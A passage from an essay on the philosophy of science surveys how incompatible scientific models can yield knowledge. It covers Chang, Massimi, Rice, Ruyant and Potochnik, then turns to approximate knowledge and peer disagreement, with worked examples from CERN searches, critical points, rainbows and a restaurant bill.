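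Chang also defends phlogiston, a substance that many eighteenth-century chemists thought burning things gave off. They believed all metals contained it, which explained why metals were alike. Antoine Lavoisier held instead that burning things combine with oxygen. This explained why a gram of magnesium leaves about 1.66 grams of ash, but not why metals resemble each other, and Lavoisier also wrongly believed that all acids contain oxygen. Chang argues that chemists dropped phlogiston too soon and might have understood electrons earlier if some had kept it.

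Realists can agree with much of this. *Model Pluralism* (Veit 2019) describes Philip Kitcher's argument that a variety of theories may be a division of labour, in which different groups try different theories so that somebody finds the right one. Veit objects that this view treats variety as something scientists should eventually overcome, whereas he thinks they will almost always need several models. On either view, scientists have reason to keep several systems without supposing that each describes a different reality.

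Chang goes further, holding that claims about what exists are true or false only within a system. In *Realism for Realistic People* (2022) he calls a thing real to the extent that people can rely on it in activities that work well together. He does not think people can make things real by believing in them, because nature can always prevent their activities from working.

A realist can accept that people need concepts to ask whether something exists and still deny that the concepts settle the answer. The phlogiston chemists were right that metals share something that matters when they burn. Metals hold some of their electrons loosely, and burning transfers these to oxygen. But the chemists thought that something left the metal and was missing from the ash, whereas the electrons are still in the ash. Electrons belong to a system too, as Chang could reply, but chemists can use that system to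 explain what the phlogiston system got right and wrong. Someone who says only that phlogiston was real in one system and oxygen in another has to leave out that explanation.

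## Rice and Massimi on models as knowledge of possibilities, 2018 to 2026

Chang lets conflicting systems coexist by making truth depend on the system. Massimi and the philosopher Collin Rice want to keep both the conflicting models and the ordinary idea of truth. They think philosophers have misunderstood what scientists learn from models. A model can help scientists find out what might be the case, what cannot be, or what would happen if things were different, even if it isn't an accurate picture of its target. Philosophers call this modal knowledge.

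### The argument that Massimi rejects

In her 2018 paper, Massimi sets out, in eight steps, the case against being both a realist and a perspectivist. She nicknames it the have-your-cake-and-eat-it argument.

1. Realists hold that scientific theories, understood as families of models, are approximately true.
2. A model is true if it represents its target accurately, at least in part. Two hidden premises lie behind this:
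   - To represent a target accurately is to map it, so that features of the model correspond one to one to states of affairs in the target.
   - These states of affairs consist in the target's having certain essential properties, and they make the model's claims true.
3. Perspectivists hold that different models represent one target in different ways, from the perspectives of different theories.
4. If representing is mapping, each of these models accurately maps essential features of the target.
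5. If states of affairs make a model's claims true, different states of affairs do so for different models.
6. Different states of affairs give the same target different essential properties.
7. So the target has inconsistent essential properties. An atomic nucleus, for example, would be essentially a drop of fluid and essentially a group of quarks.
8. Therefore nobody can consistently be both a realist and a perspectivist.

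An essential property is one that a thing cannot lose without ceasing to be what it is. Massimi thinks the argument fails because both hidden premises are too strong.

Massimi argues against the idea that representing is mapping, using the Forth Bridge in Scotland as an example. Engineers may have a scientific model of the bridge. Her son's toy version also maps it, and the picture on a postage stamp maps it more accurately than the toy does, but neither is a scientific model. So mapping is not enough to make something a scientific model.

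That is true, but the argument depends on a different claim, that a model gives knowledge of its target only if it matches the target in some respect. Such a match could be necessary without being sufficient, just as a sailor needs an accurate map even though many accurate maps would be no use.

Massimi considers a critic who objects, without appealing to mapping, that the models make contradictory claims. She answers that they contradict each other only if people read them as accurate descriptions. For example, James Clerk Maxwell worked out the laws of electromagnetism with a model in which tiny wheels turn between cells of a medium that fills space. People who treat this model as a useful fiction don't have to believe the wheels exist. But Massimi admits that anyone who treats every model this way is no longer a realist, so she needs another account of how a model can be about its target.

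Her objection to the other premise concerns false claims. Suppose it was true from the perspective of the phlogiston chemists that phlogiston escapes from burning metals, and that some state of affairs has to make this true. That state of affairs cannot be actual, because there is no phlogiston. It could be fictional, in the way that Tolstoy's novel makes it true that Anna Karenina died under a train. But then claims about phlogiston pass the test as easily as claims about oxygen, which defeats the purpose of realism.

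This is a good reason not to call the phlogiston claim "true from a perspective". It doesn't count against the view that the chemists were simply wrong, since on that view nothing makes the claim true.

Massimi also argues that the problem of inconsistent models would disappear under a less demanding theory of truth, such as deflationism, which holds that calling a statement true adds nothing to it. But a deflationist who says it is true that a tiny cube in a glass is full of water, and also true that it isn't, has still asserted a contradiction. The contradiction doesn't depend on essential properties either, since nobody needs to think that filling that cube is essential to water. People can know only what is true, and two incompatible claims cannot both be true. This simpler argument uses neither of the premises Massimi rejects. Her criticism therefore answers only one argument for the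 problem, and the rest of her solution depends on her positive account of what models are for.

### Ruling out particles at CERN

That account starts from models that Massimi calls perspectival. There are always several of them, each is partial, and scientists use them together to explore what might exist. Her examples come from the Large Hadron Collider at CERN, where physicists smash protons together. Some physicists there were looking for supersymmetry, a proposed extension of known physics in which every known particle has an undiscovered partner, such as the squarks for quarks and the Higgsino for the Higgs boson. The lightest partner would probably be a neutralino, which would escape the detector unseen.

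The simplest version of supersymmetry has about 120 adjustable numbers. Extra assumptions reduce these to 19, but trying only ten values for each would still give 10¹⁹ combinations, and a computer testing a thousand per second would need 300 million years to check them all. So the team that runs the ATLAS detector started from 500 million randomly chosen combinations and kept 310,327 that met certain conditions, such as agreeing with the measured mass of the Higgs boson.

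Each combination is a "model point", a full list of the new particles' masses and the ways they decay. One gives the Higgsino a mass of 2,800 gigaelectronvolts (GeV), about 3,000 times the mass of a proton, and another gives it a mass of 4,000 GeV. Massimi argues that even if these are just different settings of one model, they give incompatible descriptions of the same particle, which is all that the problem of inconsistent models requires.

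For each point, the physicists worked out what the detector would have recorded if that point were right. The searches ruled out about 40 per cent of the points, and the remaining points suggested where to look next.

The percentage of points excluded means little by itself because it depends on the range over which physicists spread them. If a search excludes every squark lighter than 1,000 GeV, it rules out a quarter of the points when they are spread evenly up to 4,000 GeV, and a tenth when they are spread up to 10,000. Either way, physicists learn that no squark lighter than 1,000 GeV exists. That is knowledge of the actual world, and it would remain knowledge if supersymmetry turned out to be false.

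The CMS team, at another detector, used simplified models, which describe just one process. In one, a collision produces two top squarks, and each decays into a top quark and a neutralino. Only the masses of the squark and the neutralino matter. For each pair of masses, physicists multiply the rate at which the squarks would appear by the number of collisions and by the share of events that would pass their selection.

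Suppose known processes should produce 10 events of the right kind, and the physicists count 9. For one pair of masses, the collisions would have produced 40 pairs of squarks, and the selection would have kept a fifth of them, or 8 events. The expected total would then be 18, and the chance of counting 9 or fewer would be 1.5 per cent. Physicists exclude a pair of masses when this chance is below 5 per cent, so they exclude this one. Heavier squarks would be produced less often. If they added only 4 events, the chance would be 11 per cent, and those masses would not be excluded.

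When physicists repeat this for every pair of masses, they get a boundary on a chart. Massimi stresses that other people can use the chart. A theorist with a different theory that also contains top squarks can check their theory against it without redoing the search. But if each squark decays this way only half the time, both squarks will do so in only a quarter of the pairs. The 8 extra events become 2, and the data no longer exclude those masses. So the physicists know only that if top squarks always decay this way, none has that mass.

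These cases show that many contradictory models can jointly give people knowledge of the actual world. But the contradictions are harmless because nobody believes more than one of the models. The models are rival candidates, like the quasi-true theories of the person in the windowless room. The cases also still rely on mapping. To get the figure of 8 events, physicists have to ask what the detector would record if a real squark had the mass in the model, and they reject the model because the actual record doesn't match.

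Massimi is right that exploring possibilities can succeed even if no point explored is accurate. But this kind of exploration, like quasi-truth, suits untested hypotheses. It gives no reason to keep a description that has already failed, such as the continuum model of water.

"Possible" also has two meanings here. Before the search, a squark of 800 GeV was possible as far as anyone knew. Whether the laws of nature allow one is a separate question, and its answer doesn't change when physicists publish a result. Till Grüne-Yanoff and Ylwa Sjölin Wirling, who co-edited the collection *Modeling the Possible* (2025) with Knuuttila and others, have argued that philosophers of science often fail to distinguish the two meanings. Massimi allows for both. But knowing that something is possible in the first sense is mostly knowing the limits of one's own evidence. The physicists at CERN learned about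 their target by ruling out possibilities of this kind, and they did not have to establish what the laws allow.

### Boiling water, magnets and universality

In a chapter of Massimi and McCoy's edited collection, Rice discusses the harder case of models that scientists keep using even though they know the models are badly wrong. Most philosophers think that a model explains something by accurately representing the features that make a difference to it. If so, conflicting models imply conflicting claims about which features matter. Rice thinks this view confuses how a model helps people understand a phenomenon with which features of the phenomenon it gets right.

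Rice answers the question about understanding with an idea from physics. Physicists put very different systems in the same universality class when they behave alike in some respect. Rice extends the term to include imaginary systems, such as the one a model describes. He argues that if a model is in the same class as its target, people can learn from the model how the target would behave, even if the model distorts nearly everything else.

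The standard example is the behaviour of matter near a critical point. As water heats up in a strong sealed container, the liquid expands and the vapour above it gets denser, until at about 374 °C the two become indistinguishable. Just below that temperature, the difference between their densities shrinks in proportion to (T_c − T)^0.326, where T_c is the critical temperature. Each time the temperature gets ten times closer to T_c, the difference falls by a factor of about 2.1. Other fluids have the same exponent, and so do some magnets as they lose their magnetism on heating.

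Physicists can calculate the exponent from a crude model. They divide space into a grid of boxes, each either full or empty, and let full boxes attract their neighbours. Water molecules don't sit in boxes, and the model leaves out their shape and nearly all the rest of their chemistry, but it still gives 0.326. The same grid is a model of a magnet if "full" and "empty" become "up" and "down".

Johannes van der Waals's equation of 1873 describes a model that looks more like water but does worse. Its molecules have a size and move about freely, but each is subject only to the average pull of the others. The model gives an exponent of 0.5, so the density difference falls by a factor of 3.2 instead of 2.1.

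In the 1970s physicists worked out why the grid succeeds, by a method called renormalization:

1. Group the boxes into blocks and replace each block with a single larger box that summarises it.
2. Calculate how strongly the larger boxes attract each other.
3. Repeat.

Near the critical point there are dense and thin patches of every size, so the overall pattern looks the same after each round, while the details of the molecules matter less and less. For systems whose parts attract only their near neighbours, the two things that still matter at the end are the number of dimensions and whether the quantity that vanishes at the critical point can take only two opposite values, like up and down, or can point in any direction.

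Anyone who understands this knows how water would behave in conditions that may never arise. If its molecules attracted each other more strongly, the critical temperature would change but the exponent wouldn't. If the fluid were a layer one molecule thick, the exponent would be 1/8, and the density difference would fall by a factor of only 1.3. These statements are true of water, though people learn them from a model in which water sits in boxes.

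Rice concludes that scientific understanding is factive, meaning that it requires truth. He disagrees with the philosopher Catherine Elgin, who argues that idealizations are part of what scientists understand, so understanding cannot require truth. Rice answers that scientists use idealizations to reach their understanding and can then leave them out of it. He seems right about the critical point, since someone can know how the exponent depends on the number of dimensions without believing in the boxes.

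It is less clear that the example shows accuracy is unnecessary, because the grid shares with water the few features that matter: three dimensions, two phases and short-range attraction. Renormalization shows that nothing else makes a difference. For this reason, Marc Lange objected that an earlier version of this account, by Robert Batterman and Rice, risks becoming the ordinary view that a model explains by sharing features with its target. Rice replies that people can be justified in using a model without knowing which parts of it are accurate.

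In 1945 Edward Guggenheim showed that the densities of eight substances fall on nearly the same curve. Physicists took decades to explain why, and until then they could only guess whether the next substance would follow the curve.

Lange also objected that if being in the same class were enough to explain behaviour, real water could equally explain what the grid does. Rice answers that being in the same class only justifies using the model, and that an explanation must also include what the behaviour depends on. Scientists reason from the grid to the water because the grid's behaviour is what they can calculate.

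### Colonies of cells

Rice's biological example is the simulation of living cells. Some biologists use cellular automata, in which each cell has a fixed size and shape. Others use Potts models, in which cells change shape as their neighbours press on them. Continuum models represent spreading tissue without separate cells. Taken literally, these descriptions are incompatible.

Suppose that only the cells within 50 micrometres of the edge of a flat, round colony have room to divide, and that this strip would double its area in a day. In a large colony of radius R, the strip has an area of about 2πR × 50 and grows at a rate of ln 2, or about 0.69, per day. The new tissue is spread around the edge, so the radius increases by 50 × 0.69 ≈ 35 micrometres a day, however large the colony is. In a colony so small that every cell has room to divide, growth is exponential instead.

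Neither result depends on the shape of the cells, or even on whether the model has separate cells. In 2009 Helen Byrne and Dirk Drasdo, whose work Rice cites, compared a model made of individual cells with a continuum model. They found that growth in both was exponential at first, and that the diameter then increased at a steady rate.

So biologists who disagree about how to represent cells can agree that if the strip were twice as wide, the colony would spread twice as fast. The models differ on other matters. For example, if pressure stops cells from dividing, a model with rigid cells is poorly suited to studying that effect. Rice suggests that a real tissue belongs to many overlapping universality classes, one for each pattern of behaviour, and that conflicting models can each share a different class with it. On this view, biologists collect true information from all of the models and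 don't need a single master model.

The proposal is attractive but mostly undeveloped in biology, because Rice gives no test for whether a particular cell model and a real tissue are in the same class. Physicists can use renormalization to establish this for the critical point. For colonies, the evidence is that the models and the tissue grow alike, which tells us little about anything the experimenters haven't measured.

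Information about what would happen can also be contradictory. The two models of water make opposite predictions about how a speck of dust would behave. Rice thinks the liquid drop and shell models of the nucleus might belong to different classes, but the drop model is wrong about the energy needed to remove a neutron from lead-209. Before people can use several models, someone therefore has to work out where each class ends.

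Juha Saatsi's chapter in the same collection discusses a case where such information survived the replacement of several theories. A rainbow appears at an angle of 4r − 2i from the point opposite the sun, where i is the angle at which light enters a drop and r is the angle at which it bends inside. The bright bow forms when cos² i = (n² − 1)/3, where n measures how strongly the material bends light. For water, n is 1.33 and the angle is 42 degrees. If the drops were glass, with n = 1.5, the angle would be about 23 degrees.

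Isaac Newton thought light consisted of tiny bodies and Thomas Young thought it was a wave, but this calculation works on either view. People with incompatible beliefs about light could therefore know the same fact about what rainbows depend on. Saatsi thinks a realist needs to believe in such dependencies and little else. Unlike Rice, he denies that gaining understanding is the same as gaining knowledge, because false ideas about light helped people understand rainbows, often without anyone knowing they were false. He and Rice agree, however, that the dependencies have to be real.

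The facts that Rice and Saatsi have in mind are much like Chakravartty's dispositions, since both concern how a thing would behave in various conditions. Rice adds a reason why a false model can be a reliable guide to such facts.

### Judging a claim from another perspective

Massimi's 2018 handbook chapter "Perspectivism" places perspectival realism between realism and its rivals. Whether such a middle ground exists depends on what perspectivists say about truth. In "Four Kinds of Perspectival Truth", also from 2018, Massimi proposes that scientists make claims by the standards of their own perspective, but that people in later or rival perspectives must be able to assess whether the claims meet those standards.

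The viscosity of water illustrates the idea. Engineers say that water is viscous because this accounts for the drag in their pipes. Physicists who think in terms of molecules can confirm the claim, since faster molecules wander into slower layers and pass on momentum, which produces drag. The eighteenth-century theory that heat is a fluid, called caloric, failed to account for the heat that bodies give off, which was its proponents' own aim. In 1798 Count Rumford found that boring a cannon with a blunt tool produces heat for as long as the boring continues, but if heat were a fluid, the metal should run out of it.

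Ruyant (2020), in *Perspectival Realism and Norms of Scientific Representation*, asks what exactly a perspectivist could make relative to a community. He distinguishes two kinds of rules that scientists follow when they use models:

- Norms of relevance determine what a model can be about. A model made of H₂O molecules, for example, is relevant only to water.
- Norms of accuracy determine what it would take for the model to be right. This model is accurate if the water really consists of H₂O molecules.

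A theory is then true if each of its models is accurate wherever it is relevant. This requires separate rules for relevance and accuracy. Without rules for relevance, a theory of optics would be false because it doesn't describe fire. If the two sets of rules were the same, no theory could be false, because a model that failed to fit something would not be about it.

This leaves a perspectivist with three options. One is to say that only relevance is relative to a community. Fishermen, cooks and biologists sort fish differently, and what each group believes about its own categories can be true for everyone. But if two incompatible models apply to different situations, ordinary realists can also accept both, and if they apply to the same situation, at most one can be accurate.

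Another option is to make only accuracy relative to a community's norms. Music magazines agree on what an album is and still publish different lists of the year's best. Similarly, the nucleus would be a drop by one community's norms and a set of shells by another's. This view makes it hard to explain why both models succeed, since neither community's success would be due to what the nucleus is like. Ruyant thinks the best defence is that the models capture relations in the world. That brings the view close to structural realism, which holds that scientists know the structure of the world rather than the nature of the things in it.

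Both options have a further problem. "This gas consists of molecules" is a claim about the accuracy of a model of the gas. Physicists also have models of molecules, which are relevant only if molecules exist. If accuracy is relative and relevance is not, then the existence of molecules is both relative and not relative.

Making both kinds of norm relative removes this inconsistency. Ruyant argues that it also removes the realism, because theories then describe perspectives rather than a world independent of them. Such a perspectivist can still talk about progress. When a theory made in one perspective succeeds in another, people learn that it holds by the norms the two share, which form a broader perspective than either but still a perspective.

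Ruyant deliberately leaves Massimi's account out of this scheme. He reads her as making the standards of justification relative, not the content of claims, and doubts that this is an alternative to ordinary realism, because a justified claim can be false. Massimi's best reply is to accept the description and say that she never wanted truth to be relative. Ruyant himself argues that each way of making truth relative either fails to reconcile the models or gives up realism, which supports her reply.

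### Massimi's blueprints and phenomena

In *Perspectival Realism* (2022), Massimi defines a scientific perspective as the actual practice of a community at a particular time. It includes the claims people make, the tools and theories they use to make them reliably, and the principles by which they justify their methods. For Massimi, whether somebody is justified in making a claim depends on the perspective, but its truth depends on how the world is.

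Continental drift illustrates the difference. When Alfred Wegener proposed it in 1912, most geologists rejected it, partly because nobody knew of a force that could move a continent. Geologists changed their minds in the 1960s after studying the magnetism of the sea floor. The continents had been moving a few centimetres a year throughout, while the evidence and methods changed.

Massimi also extends her account of models from those used in the searches at CERN to much older and more successful models. She compares models to an architect's blueprints. A blueprint looks little like a house, but the carpenter and the mason can both work from it, each drawing different conclusions. From a model, scientists draw conclusions of the form "if this is the case, that may be the case".

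The review *Perspectival Realism by Michela Massimi* (2023) discusses one of her cases, the stability of atomic nuclei. Mineralogists, chemists and others had collected data on how common different isotopes are. Tin, for instance, has ten stable isotopes, while its neighbour antimony has two. People needed a model of the nucleus to learn from such data which nuclei are stable and why.

Massimi's realism is about phenomena, whereas realists usually ask whether things like electrons exist. By phenomena she means stable events, such as the bending of cathode rays in a magnetic field. These events are stable because some of their features depend on others in a lawlike way, regardless of who observes them. They count as phenomena when people can infer them from different data and in different perspectives, which Massimi calls modal robustness.

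Another of Massimi's cases is the charge of the electron. In 1898 J. J. Thomson measured the charge on ions by forming a cloud of droplets around them. He calculated the size of the droplets from how fast they fell, worked out how many there were and divided the total charge by that number. He got 2.2 × 10⁻¹⁹ coulombs. Thomson thought of charge as the end of a tube of electric force.

Max Planck calculated the charge from his formula for the light in a hot box, which involves no such tubes. The formula gave him Boltzmann's constant, from which he calculated that a mole contains 6.2 × 10²³ atoms. It takes 96,500 coulombs to deposit a mole of silver from a solution, so each atom must carry 96,500 / (6.2 × 10²³) ≈ 1.6 × 10⁻¹⁹ coulombs. His figure was within 3 per cent of the modern one. Thomson's was about a third too high, but close enough to suggest that both men were dealing with the same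 thing.

Agreement between such different methods is excellent evidence, but realists have long said the same about agreement between different instruments. Some reviewers have raised a similar objection to Massimi's book as a whole. They argue that everything realist in it, such as the stable events and the lawlike dependencies, is independent of perspective, and that the parts that do depend on perspective would suit an anti-realist just as well.

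Massimi could reply that she set out to explain how people in particular times and places come to know about a world that doesn't depend on them, so the realism and the perspectives were meant to serve different purposes. This is a fair defence of the book, though it also means that perspectives don't reconcile incompatible claims. Two communities can both be justified in believing things that contradict each other, but at most one of them has knowledge, and how they should respond when they learn of each other is a question about disagreement.

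### Whether two communities are studying the same thing

Thomson and Planck could compare their results because both were values of the same quantity. Potochnik (2023), in *Perspectival Realism. By Michela Massimi*, doubts that science usually works like this. In Massimi's account, people in different perspectives have to negotiate about what exists. But Massimi defines a perspective so broadly, as a community's claims, tools and standards together, that Potochnik wonders how often anyone negotiates across two of them. Perhaps the scientists in Massimi's examples already shared most of a perspective, and what they shared made agreement possible.

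Massimi writes that perspectives overlap and change, and that people have always traded instruments and techniques between them. Her account makes negotiation easier to understand, but in giving it she partly concedes the point. Thomson and Planck disagreed about the nature of charge, but they used the same units and relied on much of the same physics.

Potochnik also worries that different communities may never settle on one phenomenon. She cites Longino's finding that researchers in different fields define aggression differently. The differences suit each field's aims and show no sign of disappearing. On this view, the question of what aggression is may have no answer until somebody specifies the purpose.

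Potochnik also asks why Massimi's realism ends in natural kinds, the groups into which nature supposedly falls. Massimi's kinds are open-ended groups of phenomena that people have put together over time and could have grouped differently. Still, Massimi expects people to work towards common groupings, whereas Potochnik thinks scientists may permanently need groupings that cut across each other.

For example, someone who classifies animals by ancestry puts a salmon closer to a cow than to a shark, because the salmon and the cow share a more recent ancestor. A fishing inspector groups the salmon with the shark. Neither is mistaken. Potochnik suggests that scientists know patterns, which things share in some respects and not in others. This is also a form of realism, and it creates no incompatible truths, because both people can agree about the salmon's ancestors and about where it lives.

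People can reasonably group things in more than one way, but whether two communities have come across the same thing is usually a matter of evidence. In 1896 Pieter Zeeman found that a magnet broadens the lines in the light from glowing sodium. He and Hendrik Lorentz concluded that the light came from charged particles with about 10¹¹ coulombs per kilogram, a thousand times the figure for hydrogen ions. The next year Thomson bent cathode rays with magnets and electric plates and found roughly the same ratio, whichever gas he put in the tube. Nobody had arranged for the two figures to agree. There is no such result for aggression, and the fact that researchers in different fields use the same word does not show that they have measured the same thing.

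## Approximate knowledge and disagreement in epistemology

Suppose Ann and Ben measure the depth of a pond at the same spot on the same afternoon. If Ann reports exactly 5.0 metres and Ben exactly 5.4, at most one of them knows the depth. But if each allows for an error of up to 0.3 metres either way, Ann claims only that the depth is between 4.7 and 5.3 metres, and Ben that it is between 5.1 and 5.7. Both claims are true if the depth is between 5.1 and 5.3 metres, so Ann and Ben can both have knowledge. Someone who knows that both claims are true knows more than either of them, because the possible depths then span 0.2 metres instead of 0.6.

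Scientists can reconcile many conflicting measurements by stating margins of error, but they cannot use this method to reconcile the claim that water is continuous with the claim that it consists of particles. A margin of error makes sense for a depth, which can be wrong by a little or a lot, but not for the claim that water is continuous.

One could compare the two models on a common scale, such as density. In the continuum model, water has a density of one gram per cubic centimetre at every point. In real water, the density is less than a thousandth of that at almost every point, but about 200 trillion times the continuum value inside an atomic nucleus. A tolerance wide enough to cover these densities would make the continuum model's claim true of steam and lead as well. If Ann and Ben average the density over each cubic micrometre instead, a tiny tolerance is enough. But these averages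 don't describe what fills the gaps between molecules, which is where the two models conflict.

Tolerances do reconcile some of the models' predictions. In the continuum model, a speck of dust one micrometre wide does not move in still water, whereas in the particle model it typically wanders a micrometre or two in a second. Both models support the prediction that after a second it will be within ten micrometres of where it started. After an hour, though, it will typically be about a tenth of a millimetre away, which only the particle model predicts.

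### Whether anyone can know a false claim

If the pond is 5.2 metres deep, most epistemologists would deny that Ann knows it is 5.0 metres deep, because that is false. They can still say she knows it is about 5.0 metres deep. Paul Teller similarly distinguishes the false statement that John is precisely six feet tall from the true statement that he is six feet tall, or close enough.

In *Knowledge and Truth*, Wesley Buckwalter and John Turri argue that requiring knowledge to be true leads towards scepticism, because so much of what people take themselves to know is only approximately true. For example, scientists at NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory use 3.141592653589793 as the value of pi, which has infinitely many decimals. For a circle fifty billion kilometres across, this makes the circumference about a centimetre too short. But pi does not exactly equal that number, so if knowledge must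 be true, the scientists cannot know that pi has this value.

The obvious reply is that the scientists know something strictly true, that the number is correct to fifteen decimal places. This works well for people who know they have rounded, but less well for someone who believes a precise figure and has never thought about a margin of error, because they may not believe what they are said to know. Dellsén and Norton raise a similar worry about Bird's claim that scientists know their false theories to be approximately true.

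Buckwalter and Turri propose instead that people can know a false claim if it is close enough to the truth for their purposes. They tested whether people use "know" in this way in *Knowledge, Adequacy, and Approximate Truth*. In the first experiment, 829 people in the United States each read one short story. In one story, an engineer called Drew has to fit a structure to a foundation that is 9,910 inches long. Drew uses a figure of either 9,910 or 9,905 inches. In some versions the structure will fit only if the figure is exactly right, and in others it will fit if the figure is within 10 inches. Other stories concerned different questions, such as the price of a ticket. Participants then rated statements such as "Drew knows the length of the foundation" from 1 (strongly disagree) to 7 (strongly agree).

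In the second experiment, 405 new people read the ticket story and chose whether to say that Drew "knows" the cost or "only thinks he knows" it. This tested whether people had called the false answer knowledge only because it seemed like knowledge to Drew.

| Drew's answer | Average rating for "knows" (1 to 7) | Chose "knows" |
|---|---|---|
| True, exact answer needed | 6.32 | 90% |
| True, margin allowed | 6.14 | 87% |
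| False, margin allowed | 4.41 | 62% |
| False, exact answer needed | 3.35 | 35% |

People were much more willing to call a false answer knowledge when it was good enough for the task. Their judgements of whether the answer was true and whether it was adequate predicted their knowledge ratings about equally well. Buckwalter and Turri tentatively suggest that truth is typical of knowledge but not required for it, much as flight is typical of birds. On this view, a useful false answer can be knowledge, just as an ostrich is a bird.

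The results are weaker evidence against the truth requirement than they may seem. A rating of 4.41 is only just above the midpoint of 4, and 38 per cent of the second group said that Drew only thinks he knows. Also, "Drew knows the length of the foundation" could be true because Drew knows that it is about 9,905 inches long, which is true. Nobody asked whether Drew knows that it is 9,905 inches long, and Buckwalter and Turri themselves recommend testing more specific statements.

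Their proposal would certainly solve the problem of inconsistent models, perhaps too easily, because it rejects the premise that people can know only what is true. An engineer's belief that water is continuous, filling every part of the space it occupies, is good enough for designing breakwaters, so under the proposal she would know this. If she took up chemistry, she could also know that water is not continuous, and could then infer a contradiction from two things she knows. Some philosophers who accept that people can know falsehoods would require closeness to the truth instead of usefulness. That would probably rule out knowing that water is continuous, but how close a claim is to the truth can depend on which features people count.

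### Knowledge inferred from a falsehood

People may be able to learn something true from a false claim, even if nobody can know the false claim itself. In 2005 the philosopher Ted Warfield imagined a speaker who counts 53 people in the audience and concludes that his 100 handouts will be enough. The speaker has counted one person twice, and there are only 52. He seems to know that he has enough handouts, although he inferred it from a false belief.

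Critics answer that the speaker's knowledge does not depend on his false belief. He also believes, or could easily come to believe, that there are about 53 people, and this true belief is all he needs. This answer is harder to apply to an engineer who calculates from the continuum model that the next crest will arrive in about eight seconds, because she may never have had any belief about the average density of a cubic micrometre. Peter Klein suggested in 2008 that a false claim can still lead to knowledge if a true claim follows from it and the person's evidence supports the true claim. The engineer seems to meet this condition. If water filled every gap, it would also be smooth at the scale of a micrometre, which is true, and a century of successful predictions about waves supports this.

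Such reasoning differs from a lucky guess because the speaker could have miscounted by forty people and his conclusion would still have been right. Drude's value for the ratio of a metal's two conductivities was also roughly right, but if he had corrected only one of his two large mistakes, his answer would have been wrong by a factor of about a hundred.

So two people can use incompatible models and both gain knowledge, if the errors in each model make little difference to the conclusions they draw from it. The engineer knows when the crest will come and the chemist knows how fast the dye will spread. These facts are compatible, and neither person has to know that their model is true.

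### Elgin on claims that are true enough

Elgin, whose view of understanding Rice rejects, thinks this gives the models themselves too small a role. In *True Enough* (2017) she argues that science aims chiefly at understanding, which belongs to whole bodies of claims, models and methods and does not require each of them to be true. A claim is true enough when its inaccuracy makes no difference for the purpose at hand.

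One of her examples is a schoolchild who thinks humans descended from apes. If the child is thinking of chimpanzees or gorillas, this is false, because humans and the apes alive today descended from a common ancestor. Yet the child has some understanding of human evolution, and more than a classmate who thinks humans descended from butterflies. Another example is the ideal gas law, which relates a gas's pressure, volume and temperature on the assumption that its molecules take up no space and do not attract each other. For nitrogen in a room, the law is accurate to a few hundredths of 1 per cent. At 300 times atmospheric pressure, nitrogen takes up about 14 per cent more space than the law predicts. The law is therefore true enough for filling a balloon but not for designing a high-pressure cylinder.

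If understanding does not require truth, the argument that at most one of two incompatible claims can be knowledge does not apply to it. The engineer and the chemist could then both understand water using models that contradict each other.

Emily Sullivan and Kareem Khalifa objected in 2019 that the falsehoods in such cases have no value of their own. The ideal gas law works for the balloon because the molecules fill less than a thousandth of the space inside it and are usually too far apart to attract each other much. Someone who knows these truths seems to understand everything about the balloon that they could learn from the law. Elgin would answer that a simplified model draws attention to a pattern that would be hard to see in the full truth. She compares models to samples, such as a paint shop's colour card, which shows people a colour but not the shape of their walls. That explains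 why scientists need the false model to reach their understanding, but it doesn't show that what they understand includes anything false.

Massimi worries instead about losing the ability to judge a scientist's claims one at a time. J. J. Thomson was right about the ratio of the electron's charge to its mass and wrong that electrons sit in the atom like plums in a pudding. If philosophers assessed only his understanding as a whole, they would lose that distinction, which people also need to decide which parts of two conflicting accounts to keep.

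### The restaurant bill

Ann and Ben could reconcile their reports of the pond's depth because both had allowed for error. Often people make no such allowance and then find that someone equally competent disagrees with them. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, epistemologists have only recently begun to study this situation. *Epistemology of Disagreement* (Christensen, 2007) contains the best-known example.

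Five friends agree to add a 20 per cent tip to a restaurant bill and split the total equally. Two of them work out the shares in their heads. One gets $43 and the other gets $45. They have done this many times and usually agree, and when they have disagreed, they have been right equally often. Neither is tired or drunk. Philosophers call such people epistemic peers, meaning they have the same evidence and are equally good at judging it.

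Christensen thinks that each person should become less confident in their own answer and give the two answers roughly equal credence, rather than settle on $44, which neither calculation supports. Philosophers who favour this sort of adjustment are called conciliationists, and their opponents hold views called steadfast.

Thomas Kelly argues that if I have judged the evidence correctly and you disagree, then you have misjudged it, and this difference between us is a reason for me to stand firm. Christensen replies that your disagreement is equally good evidence that I have made the mistake. If my watch reads 4:10 and my friend's identical watch reads 4:20, I have no reason to trust mine merely because it is on my wrist. Kelly's side can object that a person's reasoning is not like a watch, because people have to judge from their own point of view. But before two friends add up the same figures,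 both would agree that if their answers differed, either could be wrong. Each knew then that their own reasoning would seem convincing, so the fact that it now does is no reason to change that judgement.

This doesn't mean people should always yield. If one friend announces that each share is $450, more than the whole bill, the other can ignore it. Christensen's reason is that checking an answer against the total is far more reliable than mental arithmetic, and the friend evidently hasn't done it. High confidence alone doesn't justify ignoring someone. Suppose a lottery has a million tickets, and each player finds their number by adding three figures printed on the ticket. I add up my friend's figures and conclude that she has lost, as I expected. She adds them up and concludes that she has won. Christensen thinks I should now take her claim seriously, and a rough calculation supports him.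 If each of us gets one sum in a hundred wrong, the chance that she has won and I made a mistake is about the same as the chance that she has lost and her mistake produced exactly the winning number. The probability that she has won therefore rises from one in a million to roughly a half.

Scientific disagreements often concern how to weigh evidence rather than whether someone has made a mistake. Christensen imagines two doctors who have studied the same patient and the same literature. One theory of the illness is simpler, and the other fits the data a little better. The first doctor gives the simpler theory 65 per cent credence, and the second gives it 35. They might call both views reasonable, but if the simpler theory calls for an excruciating treatment, the first doctor can hardly order it while admitting that the evidence supports her colleague's view just as well. Christensen argues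 that she must either think her colleague has weighed the evidence badly or move towards his opinion.

At the time he assumed that any body of evidence supports only one fully rational response. He later told the website 3:16 AM that he had completely changed his mind about how closely that assumption is tied to conciliationism, and that he now considers the two largely separate issues.

### When both people are roughly right

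In the restaurant case, one of the two answers is very probably correct. If each friend is right 99 per cent of the time and they disagree, there is only about a half per cent chance that both are wrong. Scientific models are different, because few scientists expect their model to be exactly true. Suppose that each of two models independently has a 10 per cent chance of being exactly right. Learning that they conflict rules out both being right. Each then has about a 9 per cent chance of being right, and there is about an 82 per cent chance that both are wrong. Giving each model a 50 per cent chance would therefore be a serious mistake.

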